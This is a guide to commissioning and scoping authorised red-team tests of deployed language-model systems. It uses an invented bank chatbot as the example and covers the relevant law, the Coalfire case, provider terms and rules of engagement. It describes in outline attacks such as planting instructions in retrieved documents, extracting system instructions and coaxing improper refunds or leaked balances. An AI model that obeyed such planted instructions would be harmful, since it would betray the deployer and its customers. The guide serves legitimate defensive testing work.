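# Authorising and Running Red-Team Tests of Deployed Language-Model Systems, and Sharing the Attacks That Work

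## What an authorised test of a language-model system is

In an authorised red-team test, an organisation lets chosen people attack one of its own computer systems to learn what a hostile person could make the system do. When the system runs on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives), testers do much of their attacking by writing. They type requests and plant documents to try to get the system to reveal information or take an action that its rules forbid. Without permission, the same conduct may break the law, so paperwork is a large part of the subject.

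The client commissions the test and is usually also the deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its staff or customers. The tester is the person or firm that attacks the system. The model provider is the company whose model the system calls, and it often sets its own terms of use.

### The parts of a deployed system

The example here is an invented bank that offers its customers a support assistant in a chat window. An outside provider owns the model, and the rest of the software runs on rented cloud servers. Before the model answers, a search component searches the bank's policy documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The assistant can also use a tool to issue refunds of up to £100.

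A customer who types a question there is using much more than a model. Most deployed systems have some or all of the following parts, which have different owners.

| Part | What it does | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text | Model provider |
| System instructions | Standing text, ahead of every conversation, on what the assistant may and may not do | Deployer |
| Filters | Check what goes into the model and what comes out | Provider and deployer, often each with its own |
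| Retrieval | Finds documents and adds passages from them to the input | Deployer |
| Memory | Keeps earlier messages, or facts about the user, for later use | Deployer, or the provider if it stores the conversations |
| Tools | Turn the model's output into actions in other software | Deployer, though another firm may own the software behind the tool |
| Hosting | Supplies the servers and the network | A cloud company |

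The division in the table is less clear inside the model. Respan, a software vendor, explains that a language model cannot tell a command from a value as a database can. The system instructions, the customer's message, retrieved passages, tool outputs and the conversation so far all reach the model as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no enforced boundary between what the bank wrote and what a stranger wrote. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document therefore arrives in much the same form as an instruction from the bank.

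How much harm an attack does depends on the other parts of the system. If an attacker gets the model to write something foolish, the bank is embarrassed, but if the attacker gets it to call the refund tool, the bank may lose up to £100 each time, unless the tool itself checks who is entitled to what refund. A test of the model alone would not show whether the tool makes that check.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

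Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming, and the boundary between them has never been clear. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines penetration testing as security testing in which evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. *Guideline on Network Security Testing* (Wack, Tracy and Souppaya, 2003) uses "red teaming" for a penetration test that upper management has approved but the IT staff don't know about. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) instead separates the two, saying that a red team in computer security models an adversary and maps weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers actively look for vulnerabilities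 in a given system.

The term broadened again when people applied it to AI. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws an AI red team looks for, though few penetration testers in 2008 would have reported either.

At the bank, a penetration tester would look for an unpatched server or a weak password that leads to the customer database. A red-teamer would try to talk the assistant into giving a refund that the policy documents rule out. If the refund tool accepts any account and amount the model passes to it, both testers might find the fault, and either could report it.

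A benchmark evaluation uses a fixed set of inputs and a fixed way of scoring the outputs, so that people can compare one model with another, or this month's version with last month's. Red-teamers instead change their approach when a model refuses, and there is some evidence that this helps. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises on models that had already gone through other evaluations, and in every one the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. However, red-team results are harder to compare, because two teams that improvise will not have run the same test.

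A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. The organisation does not choose the testers or know when they will test. Published conditions give them permission without naming them, and often include a safe harbour, which is a public promise not to take action against good-faith testers who follow the conditions.

### Payloads, and why they work only some of the time

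A payload is an input that a tester builds to make the system break a rule. It may be a prompt in the chat window, a document that the retrieval component will pick up, or a response from a tool. A payload library is a stored, labelled collection of payloads that somebody can run again.

The same payload can succeed once and fail five minutes later. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and in most deployments the software then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A different draw near the start of a reply, such as "Sorry" instead of "Sure", can change the rest of the reply. The model also receives more than the tester's words, and on the second attempt the search may return different passages or the memory may contain the first attempt. From one week to the next, the provider may also have changed the model or a filter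 without telling anyone outside.

Older testing habits are poorly suited to language-model systems. Scarfone and colleagues observed that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. With a language model, testers can easily repeat the input but may be unable to reproduce the conditions. Although one successful attack shows that the system can fail, one unsuccessful attempt shows very little, so testers repeat a payload and report its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result.

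### The three documents

Consultants usually set out the terms of a test in three documents, which they sometimes combine under one cover. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the PTES standard written by working penetration testers, treats them as separate items.

The statement of work is the commercial document, and it specifies the work and the hours. PTES advises testers to do no extra work until both sides have signed a further statement, partly because nobody can establish in a later dispute who agreed to an undocumented request.

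The rules of engagement are the written permissions and limits for the test. They depend on a scope, which sets out the systems, accounts and data the testers may access, the methods they may use, and what is off limits. PTES distinguishes the scope, which defines what the testers will test, from the rules, which define how they will test it, and recommends separate meetings for the two.

The signed authorisation, which PTES calls a "permission to test" memo, is the document in which someone with the power to allow the attack does so. For the bank, the statement of work might provide for two weeks of testing and a report, the rules might allow attempts to obtain improper refunds on dummy accounts, and an executive would sign the authorisation. That signature covers only what the bank has the right to permit, and PTES notes that a client cannot give permission on behalf of its third-party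 providers.

In practice the documents overlap. Scarfone and colleagues define rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints on the testing, which the parties establish before it starts and which give the team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. On that definition the rules are themselves an authorisation, and the guide's template for them ends with a signature page for the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management. The guide also suggests a memorandum of one or two pages, which testers can show to a system owner or user as proof that they may have access.

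This 2008 definition is still in use, and NIST's online glossary repeats it word for word under *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, but the phrase is older. Wack and colleagues wrote in 2003 that testers need formal permission before a penetration test, and that people often call this permission the rules of engagement. The 2008 guide, which replaced theirs, adds a reason for having such rules on top of an ordinary assessment plan. An organisation's own policies usually forbid attacks on its systems. The rules of engagement lift this prohibition for the people and activities they describe, whereas a plan that only schedules the work leaves it in place.

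Both guides are about computer networks, where a target can be defined by its network addresses and the systems that are off limits can be put on an exclusion list. The bank's assistant may have a single address but use a provider's model, a cloud company's servers and the bank's own refund tool, so a tester can learn almost nothing from a list of addresses about what they may do to the assistant.

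### What people were calling red teaming in 2024

By 2024 companies and governments often invoked red teaming, and Feffer and colleagues studied what people did under that name. They searched for reports and news stories and ended with six cases: exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also reviewed 104 research papers, found through keyword searches and by following references, and the public comments NIST had received on the subject.

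The cases had little in common. One team investigated risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisations ran a single round of testing, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Experts generally had few limits on their time, and in two cases testing reportedly lasted six or seven months before release. Sometimes the experts also had a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Crowdworkers reached the model only through its programming interface and spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, some understandably kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, but this is a poor way to explore a system.

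Reporting varied as much as method. In three of the six cases, the organisers published examples of failures, and in one of those three they released all 38,961 attacks. None of the findings led a company to withhold its model. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders had trouble judging whether the fixes were sufficient.

Feffer and colleagues separated "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, whose definition and seriousness people disagree about, from "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private information, which nobody wants in any context. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. A bank worries mostly about consentive risks. For example, its assistant might disclose another customer's balance, and whether it did so is not a matter of opinion. A bank looking for methods in this literature would therefore have found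 fewer papers on its main concern.

The survey is a limited guide to commissioned tests. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their six cases do not reflect the full range of practice, since companies choose what to disclose. Most of the cases also concern developers examining their own models. A client that hires a firm to attack one finished assistant has a narrower question and can specify the form of the answer in the contract, so some of the vagueness need not apply. Feffer and colleagues still concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", a show of protection without the substance. As a remedy, they drew up questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model is under test, what guardrails it already has, who will see the report and who must carry out the fixes. A client could usefully bring that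 list to its first meeting with a tester.

### What OWASP has settled since

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose guides many security teams use for ordinary web software. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) opens with definitions and a comparison with traditional red teaming, roughly the areas where the survey had found the most confusion. OWASP (2025) announced that the guide would cover problems ranging from flaws in the model to pitfalls in system integration. TrustThink's summary, also titled *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), lists the guide's four layers of assessment as model, implementation, system and runtime. A client can use these layers to specify what it is buying, since "test our AI" might mean any of them.

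A longer GenAI Red Teaming Manual followed in 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the Manual and has one of its techniques in the appendix, describes eight phases. Testers plan and set the scope, gather intelligence on the target, and map every point at which someone could reach or influence it. They then attack, examine whether a compromise can outlast one chat session or gain further powers, and measure the consequences. Evaluation and reporting come next, followed by remediation. For scoring, the Manual includes attack success rate and pass@k, which here is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so the result need not depend on a single attempt. OWASP's project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, also lists criteria for judging firms and tools that offer AI red teaming.

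Clients and testers now have a common vocabulary and a rough order of work, neither of which they had in 2024, but "standardised" is perhaps too strong a word. The guides are not binding, and the Manual was still open for public comment in July 2026. Even OWASP's own publications differ on the sequence of work. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* divides the job into other steps, though it also begins with objectives and scope.

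According to NeuralTrust, the Manual's last phase calls for testers to pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it. Successful attacks should also go into the client's software pipeline as regression tests, which engineers rerun whenever the system changes. Engineers cannot run an attack from a prose description alone, so the client must either receive the payloads or have someone who holds them run them on its behalf.

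## Who can authorise the test

A tester who gets the bank's assistant to reveal a stranger's balance may type exactly what a thief would type. The legal difference between them is mostly whether someone with the right to authorise the access had done so. The bank therefore has to work out who holds that right, and when a system has several owners, the bank's permission alone is seldom enough.

### US law after *Van Buren*

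The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). A person breaks its central provision by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Liability can be criminal or civil, so a company can sue under the same provision that a prosecutor would use (Gibson Dunn, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021). A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts disagreed for years about how broadly to read the word "so".

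Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, used his valid login to a police database to look up a licence plate for money, which his department did not allow. If a forbidden purpose made this hacking, an employee who read football scores on a work computer might be a hacker too. On 3 June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by 6 votes to 3. The majority read the word "so" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to mean "through the access the user has been given", according to Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Under the holding, as given in SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him. The licence-plate database was open to Van Buren, so he did not exceed his authorised access by using it for a forbidden purpose.

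Justice Barrett, who wrote the opinion, called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. As SCOTUSblog quotes her, one either can or cannot access a system, or particular areas within it. The ruling helped researchers by making it harder for a website's owner to turn a breach of the site's terms into a federal crime. It helped hired testers less. Under this inquiry, a bad motive does not make permitted access unauthorised, so good intentions presumably do not replace permission. Clients pay testers to get into areas that are closed to them, so testers still need someone to authorise that access.

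In a footnote, Barrett also left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password check, or whether a limit in a contract or policy can count. This is a marginal point for most computer systems, but it matters more for a chatbot, which has few passwords inside the conversation and many written rules.

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy guides how federal prosecutors use their discretion, but it doesn't change the statute. Companies can still bring civil claims, and state prosecutors have their own laws.

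Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty platform HackerOne, sees another gap. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026), she said the department's wording gave security researchers comfort but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne's definition, which closely follows the department's, describes good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. If the bank's assistant gives worse answers to customers with foreign names, lawyers could dispute whether that flaw counts as a security flaw.

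### UK law and its unfinished reform

The equivalent law in the United Kingdom is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with the intention of getting access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 17 comes closer than anything in the CFAA to specifying who can authorise a test. Under that section, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anybody who is. Authorisation must therefore come from someone entitled to control access to the particular program or data. Having a senior job title or paying for the test does not create that entitlement.

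The Act has no defence for people who act with good intentions, and the security industry has campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence. On 24 February 2026 a parliamentary committee debated two amendments to a cyber security bill. One would have required the government to review the need for such a defence, as its sponsor Ben Spencer explained in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The sponsors withdrew both after ministers gave assurances about the direction of policy, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. The government announced reform in the King's Speech that May. In July, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill, which is to contain the change, as "forthcoming",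 and the 1990 Act applies unchanged until Parliament passes new legislation.

The defence that Parliament may pass is modest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (May 2026) cites people whom officials had briefed. They said the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, do the work themselves, and be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Officials put the number of people with that accreditation at around 300, or about 0.4% of the workforce. These accounts are second-hand, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. CyberUp wants a broader public-interest defence, as Computer Weekly reported.

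Such a defence would be almost useless to someone testing a language model. Sending prompts to a chatbot is hardly scanning. A tester who had to stop at the first success could not measure an attack success rate or retest after a fix. The requirement to work personally is also awkward, since many testers use software to send their payloads. The Record notes that the proposals do not address tests run by AI agents.

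A researcher whose company works with the police told a senior British officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well have been right, but researchers and industry groups told The Record that nobody can buy insurance or instruct colleagues based on such a remark. The American policy offers the same reassurance, but in published form. In Britain a hired tester relies almost entirely on the client's consent, so mistakes about who can consent are more dangerous there.

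### Whether typing a prompt is "access"

All this law developed to deal with people who guess passwords and break into servers. It is not obvious that someone who types English sentences into a chat window the bank has opened to the public belongs in the same category.

Suppose a stranger gets the assistant to write a rude poem about the bank's chairman. The stranger has probably broken the terms of use, but the chat window was open to the public and the poem did not come from a restricted file. After *Van Buren*, it is difficult to find a federal hacking offence in this unless a court decides that breaking written terms can make access unauthorised.

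Now suppose the stranger gets another customer's balance. The prosecution seems to have the better case, though the Supreme Court's wording gives the defence some support. The majority equated the offence with "entering a part of a system to which a computer user lacks access privileges", as quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021). A defence lawyer would point out that the stranger never entered the database, because the bank's own software fetched the balance using the bank's privileges and handed it over. But attackers have long typed database commands into ordinary search boxes to extract websites' records, and few people would accept that they had permission to take them. Being allowed to type questions into a box doesn't give someone permission to take all the data behind it. The use of English instead of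 a database language seems a poor reason to treat the stranger differently from those attackers.

The assistant's system instructions are a harder case. The bank has told the assistant to keep them confidential, but a stranger gets it to print them. The only barrier is a sentence in the same stream of text as the stranger's words. That sentence could count as a technical limit, since the software responds to it, or as a policy that happens to be stored in a computer. Either way, it is an unusual gate if the model fails to follow it one time in 50. Barrett's footnote leaves room for both readings.

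Under the British Act, much depends on what the person knew and intended. A customer who asks an idle question and receives somebody else's balance did not intend to get unauthorised access. Professional testers without valid consent would find it hard to claim the same, because their payloads and written test plan would show what they were trying to do.

The argument also covers only typing into the chat window. Planting a document in the bank's policy store, or interfering with the software behind a tool, is much closer to ordinary hacking. Obtaining an improper refund may be fraud regardless of what the hacking statutes cover. A commissioned test usually includes some of these acts, so the client should sign an authorisation rather than rely on the chat window being open to the public and risk a court case over what "access" means.

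### The Coalfire arrests

In 2019 two security testers were jailed although a branch of state government had hired their firm, Coalfire. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, wanted Coalfire to attack its computer systems and several buildings to test their security. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn were testing the Dallas County Courthouse when an alarm went off. They were carrying a letter of authorisation.

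At first the letter worked. According to the two men's own account, *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026), they found a door unlocked, closed it, and then bypassed it to document the weakness. When the alarm sounded, they waited in the building. Six deputies and officers arrived, checked who they were and who had sent them, and told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and, according to their lawyer in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), spent less than a minute with them before deciding to jail them. He filed a complaint of third-degree burglary, a felony with a sentence of up to five years, and possession of burglary tools.

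Their client, the state court administration, said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, and not "forced entry into a building", as the Associated Press (2019) reported that September. DeMercurio and Wynn maintain that the Judicial Branch had authorised physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours.

The Judicial Branch then hired an outside law firm to investigate. The firm found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision of the testing programme, but no deception by either side (Associated Press, October 2019). The courts' IT staff had made the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it, according to KGLO's local radio report *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. The investigators also thought that the courts and Coalfire had overlooked the risk of not telling the local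 police about the tests.

Any of these failings could have caused trouble, but better drafting or a phone call would have fixed them. Fixing the problem with the building would have required the county's signature as well. Dallas County officials argued that the letter was invalid because the county, not the state, owned the courthouse. The investigators thought that the state courts probably had authority over security in the areas they managed, but could not say whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. Testers would have to go through the corridors to reach those rooms. The investigators concluded that the greatest problem was the failure to consider the counties, which provide the security for their own courthouses.

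DeMercurio, Wynn and their lawyer, Diaz, tell the story differently. Diaz calls it a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts, and six officers had read and accepted the authorisation. The two explanations are compatible. The sheriff may have been looking for a quarrel, and a letter that the building's owner had not signed gave him grounds for one. By the testers' account, a state trooper had come across them at the Judicial Branch's own building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

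Prosecutors had reduced the felony charges by November 2019 (*Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped*, Dark Reading, 2019), and by January 2020 both men had been cleared of all charges (*Exculpated*, Security Boulevard, 2020). They sued the county and the sheriff. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 to drop the case. De Mercurio and Wynn say that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. It may have restored their reputations, but it ended the case without deciding who could have authorised them to enter the courthouse. The Judicial Branch, whose authority was in doubt, could not be sued because the legislature had given it immunity.

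Iowa's chief justice, Mark Cady, changed the rules while the charges were still pending. He banned physical break-ins and out-of-hours entry at courthouses. He also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and building security. The ban on break-ins probably keeps the courts from learning some useful things, as the testers complain. The other requirements address the actual problem, since a sheriff who has commented on a contract would find it hard to treat the test as a burglary.

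### The chain of owners

The bank's assistant has several owners in the county's position and, as PTES warned, the bank cannot give permission on their behalf. In a network test, the tester can often avoid this problem by leaving the provider's machines off the list of targets. But every conversation with the assistant uses the model, so the limits of the bank's authority matter from the first prompt.

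A test may breach the provider's contract without being a crime. The provider has given the bank an account and expects prompts to come through it, so a tester who attacks the assistant through that account with the bank's consent has authorised access, at least if only technical barriers count. The provider's terms may still forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. If so, the likely result is a dispute between the provider and the bank. The provider might also suspend the account, which would leave the bank's customers without the assistant. The bank's consent cannot cover a tester who attacks the provider's own servers or reaches another company's data on them, because these are outside the bank's account.

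For the invented bank, the permissions might look like this.

| What the tester attacks | What the bank can permit | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions and the bank's own filters | Attempts to reveal, override or evade them | Model provider, if its terms restrict such prompts |
| Policy documents and the search component | Planting test documents and trying to retrieve restricted ones | The search vendor, if the bank buys search as a service |
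| Memory | Access to conversations that belong to dummy customers | Model provider, if it stores the conversations |
| Refund tool | Attempts to get improper refunds on dummy accounts | The payment company, for anything inside its own software |
| Model and the provider's filters | Use of the bank's account, within the provider's terms | Model provider, for anything outside those terms |
| Rented servers and network | Tests of the software the bank runs there, within the host's rules | Cloud company, for its own equipment and for any test its rules restrict |
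| Data of the provider's or host's other customers | Nothing | The companies that control the data, so in practice it is out of bounds |

The refund tool shows why the bank should fill in such a table before anybody signs. The tool is a few hundred lines of the bank's code that send a request to a payment company. An executive who signs for "the refund tool" may believe the signature covers the whole path from the chat window to the customer's account, but it covers only the bank's part. If a malformed request does something unexpected in the payment company's systems, the company will see an attack from the bank and have no letter explaining it.

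Authority inside the bank can be just as uncertain. The person who runs the chatbot project can probably buy a test, as the IT staff did in Iowa, but may have no authority over the payments department or its accounts. The signature should come from someone with authority over everything in the bank's rows of the table, or from several people who together have it. The authorisation should also name the testing firm and any subcontractors, because consent for one person to access a system does not extend to another. Nobody in the table can authorise producing illegal content, and the scope should deal with that limit.

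### What the model companies offer testers

A bank that gets its model from one company and its servers from another has at least two sets of terms to read. If it buys the model through a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, the model's developer may also have conditions.

The AI companies' best-known arrangements for outside testers were not designed to authorise tests on behalf of other organisations. OpenAI, for example, selects a network of outside red-teamers through an application process. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI commissions the work and decides which researchers get it, and that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI has a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. An invitation from OpenAI to attack its models permits the work OpenAI asked for, but does not necessarily permit the same person to attack the same model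 later for a bank.

Anthropic publishes a responsible disclosure policy addressed to researchers in general. They must test only to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than is "minimally required" to prove it exists. They must not remove or delete data, and they must notify Anthropic before telling a third party or the public about what they found. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

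These terms are reasonable for a stranger who happens on a flaw, but they suit a commissioned test badly. One success might be all that is minimally required to show that a payload works, but the tester has to continue long after that to measure its attack success rate. The disclosure rule is even more awkward, because a tester who relied on Anthropic's policy for permission to attack its model would have to treat the bank, which paid for the test, as a third party and notify Anthropic before reporting to the bank. The bank can avoid these problems only by getting an agreement with the provider that covers repeated attempts and lets the tester report the results to the bank.

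The bank therefore needs more on file than a general statement that the provider welcomes security research. The provider's reply should state whether the tester may try to get round the provider's safeguards or may attack only what the bank has built around the model. It should also state whether the permission covers a hired firm, which account the firm should use, and whether large numbers of automated prompts will trigger a suspension. Providers revise their terms, so the bank should keep a dated copy of the version in force when the test began and check for changes before a retest.

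An organisation should not expect the provider to share the cost if something goes wrong. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's terms disclaim all warranties in areas including accuracy, security and privacy, and are meant to protect the company from claims over the use or integration of its products.

### Safe harbours, and providers that have not signed

Independent researchers have no client to authorise their tests. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against people doing good-faith research or suspend their accounts for it. Suspension is the more immediate threat to anyone whose work depends on access to a model.

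On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard text for such a promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that run programmes on its platform can adopt it alongside a 2022 safe harbour for research on conventional software. An adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work. HackerOne says the text covers attempts to bypass safety measures and research into unintended outputs, so testing the assistant that treats foreign names badly would now be covered.

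The details of HackerOne's AI safe harbour favour researchers more than one might expect, given that HackerOne's customers are the organisations being tested. An organisation that adopts it is not supposed to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards because it dislikes the findings. Protection should not depend on the researcher having accepted particular terms beforehand. Once an organisation has switched the safe harbour on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. HackerOne has a commercial interest in these commitments, since its business needs researchers who are willing to test, but the commitments are still useful to researchers.

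A safe harbour binds only the organisation that makes it. HackerOne's applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the bank adopts it, the bank promises not to sue, but the model provider, the cloud company and the payment company make no such promise. It doesn't bind prosecutors either, although a prosecutor might well consider that the system's owner regarded the research as authorised. The adopter's promise to support a researcher against third parties is useful, but it applies only after a third party has made a claim. A more supportive client would have helped the two testers in Iowa, but they would still have needed the county's permission.

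A company's promise cannot remove every legal risk. HackerOne supports its text by citing recommendations that include exempting AI research from section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. A company can agree not to enforce its own rights under that section, but only the authorities that grant exemptions can change how the section applies to other parties' rights.

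Adopting the safe harbour also does not expand what researchers may test. HackerOne states that scope still depends on the assets the programme explicitly includes, so a bank that lists only its chat assistant has not authorised tests of its mobile app or mortgage system. The safe harbour affects only how the organisation responds to researchers afterwards.

HackerOne's guidance contains some tension here, because it also advises that protection should apply by default to all good-faith research that someone discloses ethically to the organisation. A researcher who strayed into the mortgage system by honest mistake might therefore hope that the bank would not sue. That hope is far from permission to enter the system, and HackerOne tells researchers to clear up borderline cases before they act. A hired tester has no excuse for relying on it, since they can ask the client.

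The bank cannot treat the provider's silence as consent. If the provider refuses permission or never answers, the bank can still run tests that don't use the provider's model. Its testers can send requests straight to the refund tool to see whether it checks what each customer is entitled to. Or the bank can connect its own instructions, documents and tools to a substitute model that it runs on its own equipment, under a licence that permits such tests. This would show what happens to the money when a model complies with an attack, but the bank would learn little about how often its live assistant complies, because the substitute may refuse different requests from the provider's model.

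## Writing the scope and the rules of engagement

Once the bank knows whose agreement it needs, it has to write down what they are agreeing to. Many of the fields in that document come from network testing and still work well, but it also needs fields that network testers never had to fill in, such as which version of the language model is running and how many times to repeat the same attack.

### What the guides ask for

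Scarfone and colleagues' 2008 guide for NIST has a template at the back that starts with the purpose of the test and ends with the signatures. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives 15 steps for testing systems built on language models and refers readers to the 2008 guide for conventional security. The OWASP AI Exchange focuses on how to get a usable result. A bank can use the relevant parts of each.

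| Question | Scarfone and colleagues (NIST) | OWASP AI Exchange | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Addresses or other identifiers, plus an "exclude list" | Every layer and outside input, with minimum coverage agreed beforehand | The whole system, including who supplies each part |
| Where and when? | Named test sites and hours, perhaps evenings for a live system | The versions, prompts, tools and permissions used in production | A live, staging or development environment, chosen with the people affected |
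| What may testers do? | Listed activities, including whether they may create or change files | Attacks adapted to the system, including planted documents and direct calls to tools | Attack scenarios that have passed an ethical, legal and social check |
| What counts as a result? | Weaknesses, with recommended fixes | A success rate over repeated runs, plus a list of what nobody tested | Success criteria and a number of repetitions, both fixed in advance |
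| What if something goes wrong? | Criteria for halting, a call list and a process for resuming | A severity assessment that gives weight to rare but serious harm | Stop/go criteria and an agreed escalation route |

The gaps mostly reflect the kind of testing each document was written for. The NIST template has no field for repeated runs, since an open network port will normally still be open a few minutes later. OWASP explains in its GenAI guide that tests of generative AI rarely end in a clear pass or fail, so the parties need statistical thresholds. The NIST template is still the better model for deciding who may halt a test and how it restarts. A client could sensibly fill in that template first and then add the fields that apply only to language models.

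### The decision, the system and the attacker

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), puts the decision that the evidence will support before every other field in the document. The document should also name the person who will make that decision. For the bank, the head of payments might decide whether the assistant may keep issuing refunds without staff approving each one. If no one is named, a test can produce an alarming report that nobody has to act on.

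Writing down the decision also shows whether red teaming can inform it. A successful attack proves that someone can cause a failure, but it doesn't show how often ordinary customers will encounter one. TAIRC cites a NIST pilot in which 51 red-teamers attacked applications between December 2024 and January 2025. NIST said it had not designed the pilot to imitate real use. If the head of payments wants to know how many refunds go wrong in a normal week, the bank should look at its own records.

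The next field identifies the system, and "the model" is too vague. TAIRC recommends recording the version, date of access, provider, system instructions, filters, connected tools, retrieval sources, memory state, user's role, language and sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. Any of these can change the failure rate. If the test copy always picks the most likely token while the live assistant chooses at random, a payload that never works on the copy may occasionally work on the assistant customers use. If the provider won't disclose a component, the testers should record the gap as a limitation rather than guess.

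A threat model describes the attackers the test imitates, what they want and what they can already access. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists attackers ranging from strangers on the internet to privileged administrators inside a data centre. The bank might choose a customer who wants an undeserved refund and a contractor who can edit the policy documents. It can leave out its own database administrator, who could steal a customer's balance without using the chatbot.

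### Accounts, methods and people

The testers need their own accounts, preferably for dummy customers with invented balances. If one dummy customer's balance of £4,317.62 appears in another's conversation, the testers have shown that the system leaks customer data without seeing a real customer's balance. The document should list these accounts and the internet addresses the testers will use, so that the bank can tell the test from a real attack. When the test ends, the bank closes the accounts and restores any defences it relaxed.

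Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions on methods to leave no room for interpretation. "No harmful activity" is too vague, because the whole exercise could be considered harmful. A clearer rule is "Testers may add documents to the test copy of the policy store and may not edit existing ones." The rules of engagement should also specify what testers do with anything they create. Planted documents need particular care, because deleting the original may leave a copy in the search index or a cache. OWASP AI Exchange treats that persistence as something to test in its own right.

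The data field covers how testers store, send and destroy what they collect. Some organisations bar outside testers from accessing test data after they submit the final report, and Scarfone and colleagues advise that a qualified person from the client then check that the data is gone. Such a ban would also determine, perhaps unintentionally, whether testers may keep their payloads, so the client should settle payload ownership separately. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that the contract also cover security measures, audits, a ban on subcontracting, and who pays if the test causes damage.

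Test dates should avoid planned upgrades. This means asking both the bank's engineers and the model's provider, since the provider may update or retire the model during the test. If a change can't wait, the testers should report the results from before and after it separately.

The contact list needs a person and a deputy on each side who will answer during testing hours. Someone must have the power to stop the test, and that person or someone else must have the power to restart it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend halting when an incident occurs, though in many cases only on the systems involved. The parties should define "incident" in advance. For example, getting an improper refund from a dummy account is a successful test, whereas getting a real customer's address is an incident. The rules should also specify whether testers may keep exploring a severe finding after confirming it or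 must wait for permission, so that the decision isn't left to the individual tester. TAIRC includes this point, which conventional templates miss.

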